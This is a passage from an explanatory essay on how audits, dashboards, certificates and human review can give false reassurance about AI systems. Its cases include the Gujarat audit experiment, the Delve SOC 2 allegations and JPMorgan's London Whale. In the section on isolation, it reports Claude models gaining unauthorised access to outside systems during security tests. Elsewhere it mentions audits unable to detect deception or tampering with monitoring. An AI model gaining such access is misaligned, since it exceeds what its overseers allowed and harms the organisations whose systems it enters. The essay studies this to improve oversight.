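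The contract can also exclude a fault from the audit, which lowers coverage rather than detection. If the lender hires an auditor to examine only the March version of its loan model, and only from documents, even a strict auditor will not examine the June version. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that AI developers typically give outsiders confidential access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. A developer that controls publication can keep an unfavourable report private, as some employers did under Local Law 144.

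Some of this control is legitimate. A report that explained how to get around a model's safeguards would help criminals, and a company should be able to correct an auditor's factual mistakes. But if passages have been removed from a report, readers need to know who removed them and whether the auditor agreed.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that such incentives change what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant that Duflo and colleagues studied hired a private auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution on three visits a year.

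The system already had safeguards like those that people now propose for AI. The state's pollution control board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Given this gap, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

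The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for new rules and assigned each of those plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever they found. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. Pay ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

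Towards the end, the engineering colleges also checked a sample of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. Those auditors had reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the back-checks found 19%. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just below the limit was cheaper than properly measuring a very low one.

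The published results for all pollutants allow a rough estimate of the detection rate, if we assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation:

| | Plants that chose their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to back-checks | 44% | 39% |
| Share of those violations that auditors reported | about 35% | about 86% |
| Chance of a violation after a clean reading | about 34% | about 8% |

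A clean reading from an auditor the plant had chosen lowered the chance of a violation only from 44% to 34%. These auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as within the limit, and the new rules cut that share by about 80%. More honest or more skilful auditors cannot explain the difference, because firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at plants they had been assigned than at plants that had hired them.

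About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

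Because the researchers introduced the new rules as a package, they could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but the researchers had not randomised the timing of that change. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and without random assignment, plants could still look for a lenient auditor. The reform did not reduce missing audits, since about 30% of plants filed no report under either set of rules.

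Parts of this design would work well for AI. A second team can repeat a test of a hiring tool as easily as it can measure smoke from the same chimney. It is harder to check an auditor's opinion on whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, because two careful experts might disagree and no measurement can settle it. Gujarat's regulator also acted on evidence, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, so an honest auditor gives them less reason to change than Gujarat's plants had.

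### The Delve allegations

Many software companies prepare for SOC 2 audits using a compliance platform, which collects the evidence and may also introduce them to an auditor. One such platform is Delve, a start-up that reached a valuation of $300 million. An anonymous former customer, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (March 2026) that the company wrote auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without real checks.

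The allegations rest largely on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver, who worked with users at other customer companies, found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. This count shows that the reports shared stock text, but not that they were identical throughout.

The leak included 259 "Type II" reports, in which an auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of time. According to DeepDelver, all 259 contained the same tests and the same results. Each stated, for example, that the auditor could not test the deletion of former customers' data because no customer had left during the period. If each company independently had even a 5% chance of losing a customer during its period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be less than one in 500,000. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the audited company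 had supplied a description of its business.

Delve denied issuing fake reports in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said it gives customers a draft, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Customers can choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. Delve also said similar wording is normal because companies adopt the same standard controls, and that its ready-made board minutes are templates for customers to edit, not fake evidence.

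The point about wording is fair for the list of controls, since two companies may both promise to delete former customers' data and describe that promise in the same words. But it doesn't explain why hundreds of companies would have the same test results. A draft might contain placeholder results that an auditor later replaces, but DeepDelver compared some drafts with the published reports and found no change to the text except a digital signature. The text would be unchanged whether the auditor tested everything and agreed with the draft or tested nothing. The auditors' working papers, which should contain the evidence for each test, could show whether the testing was done.

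Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, was more apologetic in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, admitting that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, halting any automation that touched audits and offering all active customers a free second audit. But Kaushik did not admit fraud, and accused the anonymous critic of stealing data for a smear campaign. Even if someone did steal the spreadsheet, that has no bearing on whether anyone carried out the tests.

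The allegations were still unproven and disputed on April 9, 2026, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). By then the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had dropped Delve from its directory, which one of the founders called "parting ways". Inc. reported that several customers, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, were moving to other platforms.

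Some of the alleged conduct would be fraud if someone did it knowingly. Other parts would be errors that a buyer could have noticed by reading the reports:

| Allegation | Would it be fraud? | What a buyer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened | Yes, if someone knowingly passed them off as real | Nothing, because the minutes are not in the report |
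| Auditors signed test results that Delve had written in advance | Yes, if they knew that nobody had done the tests | Identical results, but only by comparing two customers' reports |
| The result for a control on cyber insurance discussed security incidents instead | Not in itself | The mismatch, in a single report |
| One company's report claimed to cover all five SOC 2 subjects but contained tests only for security | Only if the company knew the claim was false | The missing tests, in a single report |

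According to DeepDelver, many buyers never looked, and quite a few large companies "just tick some internal box and move on". DeepDelver's own employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because it lacked the time to rewrite them, and kept quiet when Delve's software used those policies to give a prospective customer false answers. Auditees may therefore tolerate a weak audit for the same reason they buy one: it helps to close a sale.

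A low price can be a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat. DeepDelver reports that, after some haggling, a director of one of the audit firms offered a SOC 2 audit and a certificate for another security standard for less than $2,000 in total. A buyer can't tell from the price whether a particular audit was honest, but can ask how many hours the auditor spent on it and who chose the auditor.

The American accounting profession relies partly on peer review, in which accountants examine other firms' work. In May 2026 its professional body, the AICPA, issued guidance for peer reviewers on the risks as firms take on more SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. CertPro, a compliance company, reported that the AICPA would also expand its oversight of these reviews from June 1. Peer reviewers who read several of a firm's reports are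 well placed to notice identical results, which a customer with a single report can't do.

### The market for AI audits

SOC 2 auditors at least belong to an established profession. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, surveyed the people and organisations that audited algorithms. It recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, and formal evaluation and perhaps accreditation of auditors. *Outsider Oversight*, published the same year by Raji and other colleagues, compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. It concluded that audits were unlikely to hold AI developers to account unless the institutions around the audits were carefully designed.

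Brundage and colleagues have since proposed such institutions for the developers of the most capable AI models, along with four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the AI industry. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. An accreditation programme would certify auditors for particular kinds of work, and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

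The results from Gujarat suggest that accreditation would do little on its own. Every auditor in the experiment held a certificate that the regulator could revoke, but nobody routinely repeated the auditors' measurements. An auditor of auditors would therefore need the power and the budget to re-run tests on the AI systems. If it only read audit files, it could approve a well-documented audit of the wrong version of a system.

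Random assignment would also be harder for advanced AI than for factories. At least 34 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat experiment, and any of them could measure smoke. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and some of those organisations may have done paid work for the developer they would audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could form consortia when no single organisation has enough expertise. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They could benefit from greater demand for audits, but they also know first-hand what developers allow outsiders to see.

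Demand for audits will probably grow. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028. The annual requirement makes it harder for a developer to avoid audits altogether, but it also makes the developer a valuable client, and an auditor may be lenient to keep it. What counts as "independent" will therefore matter a great deal, because an auditor that owns no shares in a developer can still depend on it for half of its income.

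### Whether anyone else would pay

A common defence of having auditees pay is that nobody else will, so without their money there might be no audit at all. The lender's applicants would all benefit from a thorough audit of the loan model, but none would gain enough to pay for it alone. The regulator has few staff, and journalists can't get access.

This is a good argument for using the auditee's money, but not for letting the auditee choose the auditor. Lenders could pay a levy into a fund, and the regulator could use it to pay auditors assigned at random from an accredited list. The Gujarat experiment did not test a levy, since the researchers raised the money for its central fund. It suggests that better audits need not be expensive in every field. The fixed fee exceeded what plants usually paid by only 21,000 rupees (about $420), although the back-checks cost extra. A thorough audit of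 an advanced AI model would cost far more.

A regulator can have its own reasons for wanting clean reports, for instance if it has just approved the system. Assigning auditors at random limits the regulator's influence as well as the auditee's, provided that the regulator doesn't remove strict auditors from the list.

Insurers might also pay for audits, since an insurer that covers damage from a faulty model wants to know about the fault before it sets the premium. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments settle open questions about insurance for AI risks and require audits when they buy AI systems. But insurers care mainly about losses that lead to claims, and an applicant who never learns that the loan model wrongly rejected them costs the insurer nothing.

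Some safeguards work even if the auditee both chooses and pays the auditor. In 2008, credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to be paid upfront, so that a company could not withhold the fee after an unwelcome rating. The company could still choose another agency the next time. Duflo and colleagues mention this agreement but wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform, in any audit market, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

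The lender's board could go further without a new law. It could choose the auditor itself, rather than leaving the choice to the team that runs the loan model, and sign a three-year contract that the lender can't cancel because of an unfavourable finding. It could also pay a second firm to repeat a random fifth of the tests. If the auditor had invented ten results, the second firm would have an 89% chance of checking at least one of them.

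## How findings become reassurance for boards, customers and regulators

An honest auditor's finding still has to reach someone who can act on it. In the worked example with 40% coverage, a clean review lowered the chance of a fault from 20% to 13.8%. If only half of the faults that reviewers report reach the board in a recognisable form, a board that hears of no fault should estimate the chance of a fault at 17.0%.

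### From an engineer's note to the board

Suppose an engineer at the lender runs the June version of the loan model on the old applications of 200 customers who repaid their loans. The model rejects 18 of the 100 self-employed customers and 6 of the 100 employees. The engineer writes a three-page note explaining that the test covered only online applications because the branches keep theirs in another system. The engineer also asks that loan officers recheck every rejected self-employed applicant until the supplier finds the cause.

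| Written by | What the reader gets | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The three-page note | Nothing yet |
| Risk team | "Medium risk: more errors for self-employed people applying online. Staff to recheck rejections." | The size of the difference, the unknown cause and the untested branch applications |
| AI committee | "Loan model: one medium issue, manual recheck agreed" | Which customers the model treats badly |
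| Board secretary | "Loan model: no high-risk issues" | The issue itself, and the fact that the recheck hasn't started |

All of these statements are true. The recheck hasn't started because it needs two more loan officers and nobody has the budget to hire them. The risk team's phrase "applying online" is especially misleading. It appeared in the engineer's note because the test covered only online applications, but a committee member will assume that the fault affects only those applications and that the branches are fine.

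Someone has to shorten these notes. If the lender has 60 registered systems and three pages on each, the board would receive 180 pages a quarter and probably read few of them. But if each of three handovers preserves a given caveat 80% of the time, the caveat reaches the board 51% of the time. If people drop caveats independently, four such caveats would all reach the board only about 7% of the time.

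Some concerns are never written down. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, interviewed AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. They found that engineers at every level of experience worried about the harm AI can do but had little power to act on those worries. One said all the concerns were valid but "none of them get raised".

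The researchers blame five features of the workplace. Engineers work far from the people who use their systems, and leave ethical questions to tools and checkboxes. Their leaders reward speed over rigour, and commercial pressure wears down their motivation. Employers also expect them to make ethical judgments without training. At the lender, an engineer who sees a "fairness" box on the risk form may reasonably assume that the risk team checks fairness, while the risk team assumes that the engineer checked it before ticking the box.

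Interviews like these are good for showing how concerns disappear, but they cannot establish how many do or whether they were right. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins conclude that more ethics training won't solve the problem. Training probably won't relieve the pressure to work fast, but their conclusion fits poorly with their finding that engineers lack training for some of the judgments they have to make.

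### Why an untested system looks safe on a dashboard

Boards often see risk reported as coloured boxes. Suppose the lender's dashboard shows a system in red if it has a recorded serious fault that is still open, and in green otherwise. The lender has tested 20 of its 60 registered systems and found serious faults in two. The other 40 have no recorded faults because nobody has tested them, so the board sees 58 green boxes and two red ones.

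Of the systems that the lender tested, 10% are faulty, and if the rest are similar, about four of the untested ones are faulty too. The systems missing from the register have no box. A director would naturally conclude, however, that only about 3% of the systems are faulty. NASA's calculation about the shuttle's foam contained the same mistake.

The dashboard also discourages testing. All 60 boxes were green before the lender tested anything, so managers can keep a perfect score by not testing their systems, and any test risks turning a box red. If the board compares departments by their colours, it will reward the ones that know least about their systems.

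Adding a third colour, such as grey for "not tested", would give 18 green boxes, two red and 40 grey. This is an easy improvement, but a board that dislikes grey may press managers to get rid of it, and the quickest way is a desk review of each system's file. The lender could prevent this by reserving green for systems that someone has tested, and by printing the version tested and the test date in the box.

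### The London Whale

A dashboard can also turn from red to green because someone changes the measure. In 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on its London "whale trades", which were huge bets on the creditworthiness of companies, made with credit derivatives. Carl Levin, who chaired the US Senate subcommittee that investigated the trades, summarised its findings in a letter to bank regulators (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013). The bank's risk models were not AI, but the bank had most of the oversight layers that companies now set up for AI, including limits, model reviewers, risk managers and a regulator.

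The trades came from the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits. In late 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to decide how much capital a bank must hold. Traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost $400 million to $516 million. The office instead bought positions that were supposed to offset the existing ones. Between January and March 2012, the portfolio's notional size (the face value of its contracts) grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

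One of the office's limits capped its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day in ordinary markets, at a confidence level of 95% or 99%. In January the office exceeded both its own VaR limit and the limit for the whole bank. The office's analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated the risk. According to the Senate report, as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), the bank hurriedly adopted a new model in late January, during the breach, without the regulator's approval, which it should have obtained. The calculated risk fell by half overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*.

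The bank's internal model reviewers noted that staff calculated VaR for the new model on spreadsheets, in a process they called "error prone". The bank approved the model anyway, with immediate effect, and never made the systems upgrade that would have automated the calculation and justified the approval. An AI committee that approves a chatbot "subject to further testing" runs the same risk unless the approval expires when nobody does the tests.

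At the end of February, another model produced a very different estimate: the office could lose $6.3 billion over a year, up more than 300% in under seven weeks. A senior risk manager in the office called the result "garbage". The head of the team behind the model defended it, noting that the office had added $33 billion of derivatives in that time. The risk manager later testified that the figure had proved accurate, and Levin wrote that heeding it would have prevented the disastrous trades of late March.

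The model's $6.3 billion estimate was close to the bank's $6.2 billion loss, but the match is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. The estimate was for the worst loss in a year of severe market stress, at 99% confidence, and the bank lost almost that much in what Levin called a fairly benign market. The model may have been too optimistic, or the match may have been partly luck. The estimate was still useful as a warning, because its sudden fourfold rise needed an explanation whether or not the total was exact.

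The lender's board never heard about the self-employed applicants, but staff at JPMorgan routinely told managers when limits were breached. According to the Senate report quoted by Naked Capitalism, managers largely ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. When one group of breaches reached about 270% of the permitted amounts, Ina Drew, who ran the office, agreed to an increase and called the limit "old and outdated". By mid-April, the portfolio had been over that limit for 71 days and exceeded it by 1,074%, according to a notice described by Insider Monkey. Better reports would not have been enough, because managers could choose between two estimates of the risk and had reasons to prefer the lower one.

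Some of the conduct went beyond compliance theatre. The traders understated their losses by overvaluing their positions, and the bank later added $660 million to the first quarter's loss. Risk managers also kept some discussions out of writing. After an engineer emailed a suggestion for rearranging the risk models to cope with the office's growing risk figures, a colleague phoned to warn of "a bit of sensitivity around this topic" (Carrier Management, 2013). An auditor who later read the files would have seen only part of the dispute.

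Levin also asked regulators to reconsider letting banks use one set of VaR models for regulators and another for managers or investors. With separate models, a regulator and a board can each receive an approved figure for the same portfolio and reach different conclusions about its risk.

### What executives believe about their oversight

Surveys suggest that many companies have formal AI oversight but cannot find what it is supposed to control. The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (EY, 2026; Neely, 2026), published in September 2026 by the accounting and consulting firm EY, covered 202 senior AI executives at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% admitted that they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. At least 24% therefore had a policy but could not detect some of the most obvious breaches of it.

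In the same survey, 47% said their organisation had bypassed its governance process to meet a deadline, and 36% said it had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. These answers are more credible than the 98% figure, because executives have little reason to invent a failure. The true figures could be higher, since executives can't report a bypass that went unnoticed.

The most encouraging result is that 92% of companies that used formal assurance reviews found problems through them. According to Neely, the reviews also changed deployment decisions, so they were controls rather than theatre. But the 92% is a share of companies, not of reviews. If a company carried out twelve reviews, each with a 20% chance of finding a problem, it would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. Companies may also send their riskiest projects for review, and the figure doesn't show how serious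 the problems were. EY sells such reviews, so it benefits from a finding that they work.

Schellman (2026), a firm that certifies companies' AI governance, surveyed 525 US professionals who work with AI governance at companies with at least 500 employees. Its headline was that 74% of enterprises say they are ready for an AI audit but "only 27% actually are". Both figures are respondents' opinions, as nobody audited these companies. In the survey, 74% believed that their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today, and 27% described their own programme as "fully mature". These are different questions, because a company can pass an audit without a fully mature programme.

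Schellman's less prominent figures are better evidence of overconfidence. Only 44% of respondents reported having procedures for incidents involving AI. So at least 30% thought they could pass an audit without such procedures, though many auditors would probably ask to see them. Only 54% said their organisation regularly reported on AI governance to the board or senior executives, and only 36% of boards regularly discussed AI risks from suppliers. In many companies, there may be no regular way for a finding about a supplier's model to reach the board.

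Another accounting firm, Grant Thornton (2026), surveyed nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders and found that 78% lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. This is compatible with Schellman's 74%, because someone who thinks their company would probably pass belongs in both groups. The two firms also asked different people, and Schellman's respondents were partly judging their own work. Both firms sell services to companies that feel unprepared, and either result would help sell those services.

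Many boards may not have asked to hear about problems. In the same Grant Thornton survey, 48% of boards had set no expectations for AI governance, although three-quarters had approved major investments in AI (The Global Legal Post, *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit*, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported a comparable gap in a survey of 300 leaders at the largest US companies by Sedgwick, which manages risks and insurance claims. In that survey, 70% had an AI risk committee, while 14% said they were fully ready to deploy AI.

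EY (2025) asked executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY decided which answers were right, and a different expert might have accepted others. But if the result is even roughly correct, a finding could pass through every handover intact and still reach an executive who doesn't know what to do about it.

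### What a certificate covers

Customers usually see even less than a board does. When the lender buys a model, its purchasing form may have a box for "AI certification", which an employee ticks if the supplier sends a certificate. The form has no room to record what the certificate covers.

The certificate is often for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside certifier checks whether the organisation has this system and follows it. The standard sets no maximum error rate for a model, so two suppliers can hold the same certificate and sell products of very different quality. The certificate may also cover only one office or product line. If the supplier's loan model came from a company it bought last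 year, the certifier may never have looked at the team that built it.

A certified supplier may still be a better choice, because an organisation that must show a certifier how it handles changes is more likely to tell its customers about a new version. That would have helped the lender in June. The benefit depends on the certifier having done the work, and DeepDelver disputed that this happened for Delve's SOC 2 reports.

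A European customer may also look for the CE marking, which already appears on products from toys to medical devices and will appear on high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act. For most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the supplier checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the marking, which many people mistake for an official approval. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedures for those products. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

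| What the customer sees | Who made the judgment | What the customer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside certifier, about the organisation | Whether this model works |
| CE marking on a credit-scoring system | The supplier, about its own system | Whether an outsider would agree |
| A promise to follow the EU's transparency code | The company that makes the promise | Whether it meets the act's duties |

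The code in the last row helps companies meet the act's transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people that they are talking to an AI. A sponsored post by the training company QA for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, points out that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A customer who sees the marking on a self-assessed system knows that the supplier has vouched for its own product. Self-assessment is defensible because there may be too few qualified assessors for every high-risk system, and suppliers know their own systems best. The supplier is also legally responsible for its declaration and can be fined if it is false, but the fine comes after the harm, and only if someone finds out.

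### The human reviewer who may not check

Reports to boards and regulators often list a human reviewer among the safeguards. In the lender's risk assessment, a loan officer approves every decision the model recommends. A director may count this officer as a separate layer of protection. But an officer who sees only the model's score and the data behind it will tend to miss the same faults as the model.

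Suppose a loan officer handles 240 applications in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes, and accepts 99% of the model's recommendations. The lender reports this as evidence that the model is accurate. If the officer catches half of the wrong recommendations and never overrules a correct one, the model is wrong 2% of the time. But if the officer catches only one wrong recommendation in twenty, with the same 99% acceptance rate, the model is wrong 20% of the time. The lender can't tell from the acceptance rate which is true. It could find out by mixing in some recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officer catches.

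Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green argued that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Green proposed that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Four years later, *Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly warned about the illusion of control.

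AI agents make this problem harder because they take many steps and a person may see only the last one. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, December 2026) describes an EY and Oxford Economics survey of 1,754 business and government leaders. In 41% of their organisations, agents could make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, so at least 35% gave agents this authority without such controls. When an agent approves a decision, a report may call it "approved" even though no person looked at it.

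A human reviewer can do things that no model can. A loan officer who phones a rejected applicant may learn that someone typed the income with a digit missing, and can correct it the same day. To do that, the officer needs more than two minutes, information that the model didn't have, and the authority to overrule it. Directors who read "human review: yes" in the board's report can't tell from that entry whether the officer has any of these.

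## How surface and rigorous examinations differ

A director who doubts the entry "human review: yes" can ask how the auditor checked it. The auditor may have asked the head of lending, read the written procedure or watched a loan officer for an afternoon. Or they may have slipped wrong recommendations into the officer's queue and counted how many the officer caught. Any of these could produce the same "yes" in the board's report, even though the evidence ranges from one manager's word to a measured error rate.

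### Asking, reading, watching and re-running

Accountants call the basic audit procedures inquiry (asking), inspection (reading), observation (watching) and reperformance (re-running). The evidence usually gets stronger in roughly that order, but AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard for auditing a company's internal controls, ranks observation below inspection, perhaps because staff take extra care while an auditor is in the room. Under the same standard, inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works.

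DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from a forum of four British regulators, describes a similar range for software, from checking governance documents to testing outputs to inspecting the inner workings. In one of its examples, the Australian competition regulator inspected the algorithm that the booking site Trivago uses to rank hotels and found that it favoured hotels that paid higher commissions over those with the cheapest rooms.

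Suppose the supplier of the lender's loan model promises that "the model is tested for bias before every release". Last year the supplier installed eight planned updates and two urgent repairs. Its staff tested all the updates, one of them two days late, but neither of the repairs, which they don't think of as releases. The test program also skips any application without an employer's name, which leaves out most self-employed people.

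| What the auditor does | What this could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the release manager | Someone runs a bias test and can describe it | Anything the manager doesn't know or has forgotten |
| Reads the eight test reports | The late test, if the auditor compares its date with the release date | The two repairs, which have no reports |
| Watches staff test the next update | A message that the program skipped 900 of 10,000 applications | Whether staff tested the earlier versions |
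| Re-runs the test on the current version, with complete data | The model rejects self-employed people more often | Whether staff tested the earlier versions |

Re-running gives the best evidence about the model, but it can't show whether staff tested every release. To check that, the auditor needs a full list of versions, which should come from the computers that run the model rather than from the folder of test reports. If the auditor picks three of the ten versions at random and asks for their test reports, there is a 53% chance that at least one is an untested repair. Picking three of the eight reports would never reveal one, because untested repairs have no reports. This is the completeness test applied to versions instead of systems.

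A rigorous examination therefore combines procedures. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, draw on a distinction from business accounting between checking a company's records and examining how its staff produce them. The second involves asking employees about their work, observing it and looking at quality controls. An auditor who did this at the supplier would probably hear about the repairs from an engineer long before finding them in a log.

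### Whether a control is well designed and whether it worked

The supplier's testing control was faulty in both design and operation. Its rule covers only planned updates, so the design would have left the repairs untested even if everyone had followed the rule. The late test was a fault in operation, because the rule was clear and someone didn't follow it.

SOC 2 reports come in two types that reflect this difference. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. SOC 2 doesn't cover bias, but an auditor could review the supplier's testing in the same two ways. A Type 1 auditor who read the rule carefully could notice that it leaves out repairs, but only a Type 2 auditor, who checks examples from the whole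 period, would be likely to find the late test.

A Type 1 report is a sensible start for a new control, which has no history to examine, but it misleads customers who take it as proof that the control has worked. A Type 2 report can also mislead if the auditor confirms that staff ran a bias test before each release but never checks whether the test can detect bias.

A company can also have a well-designed safeguard and not use it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* is about filters that the AI developer Anthropic had already built. A reviewer who asked only whether the company had such filters would have been told, truthfully, that it did.

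Isolation from the internet is another safeguard that can be documented without being in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

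Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July 2026. In August, while assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR, Anthropic staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January. METR's request for evidence exposed this gap before METR had examined anything.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only 60% of such incidents would still have about a 13% chance of finding all four. Claude may also miss the same things when reviewing transcripts as when producing them.

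### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are for companies that develop the most capable AI models. They describe their cost estimates as having "very high uncertainty".

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
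| Access | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing power | Full access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; visits at short notice |
| Methods | The auditor's own tests; reading documents; interviews with key staff | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use; interviews across departments | Constant automatic monitoring; reviewing major decisions as staff make them | Checking the hardware itself; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
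| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Completely new methods of evasion |
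| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. Yet an auditor at that level cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and what its staff do, or systems the company hasn't disclosed. Most failures in registers and records are of these two kinds, so an AAL-1 audit would miss them.

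An AAL-1 audit is more than a desk review because the auditor runs tests on the model. But the auditor has direct evidence about only that model and relies mostly on the company's word for everything else. Some other fields wouldn't consider this an audit. Brundage and colleagues still recommend it as a minimum because it provides more evidence than a company's self-assessment.

At AAL-2, the auditor bases conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. If a developer ran a safety test five times and reported only the best result, an auditor who repeated the test would have a good chance of noticing. Brundage and colleagues recommended this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and expected it to become feasible by mid-2026. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing.

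The table reflects expert judgment, and nobody has measured how many faults each kind of audit catches. Researchers could measure this by planting known faults in a test system and having teams audit it at different levels. Until someone does, "can detect" means that an auditor has a reasonable chance of finding a fault, and a buyer who pays for AAL-2 can't know how large that chance is.

### How a correct finding can give a false picture

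An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give readers the wrong idea of a company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, which means judging a whole organisation from only a part or a simplified version of it. The error is often unintentional, since auditors naturally examine what is easiest to see, which may not be where the risk lies.

A developer may put strict controls on its public chatbot while its engineers use a version with far wider permissions. An audit of the public chatbot would be accurate but would miss the riskier version. A company can also secure the product its customers log in to but leave the model's files poorly protected. A thief who copies the files can then run the model without any of its safeguards.

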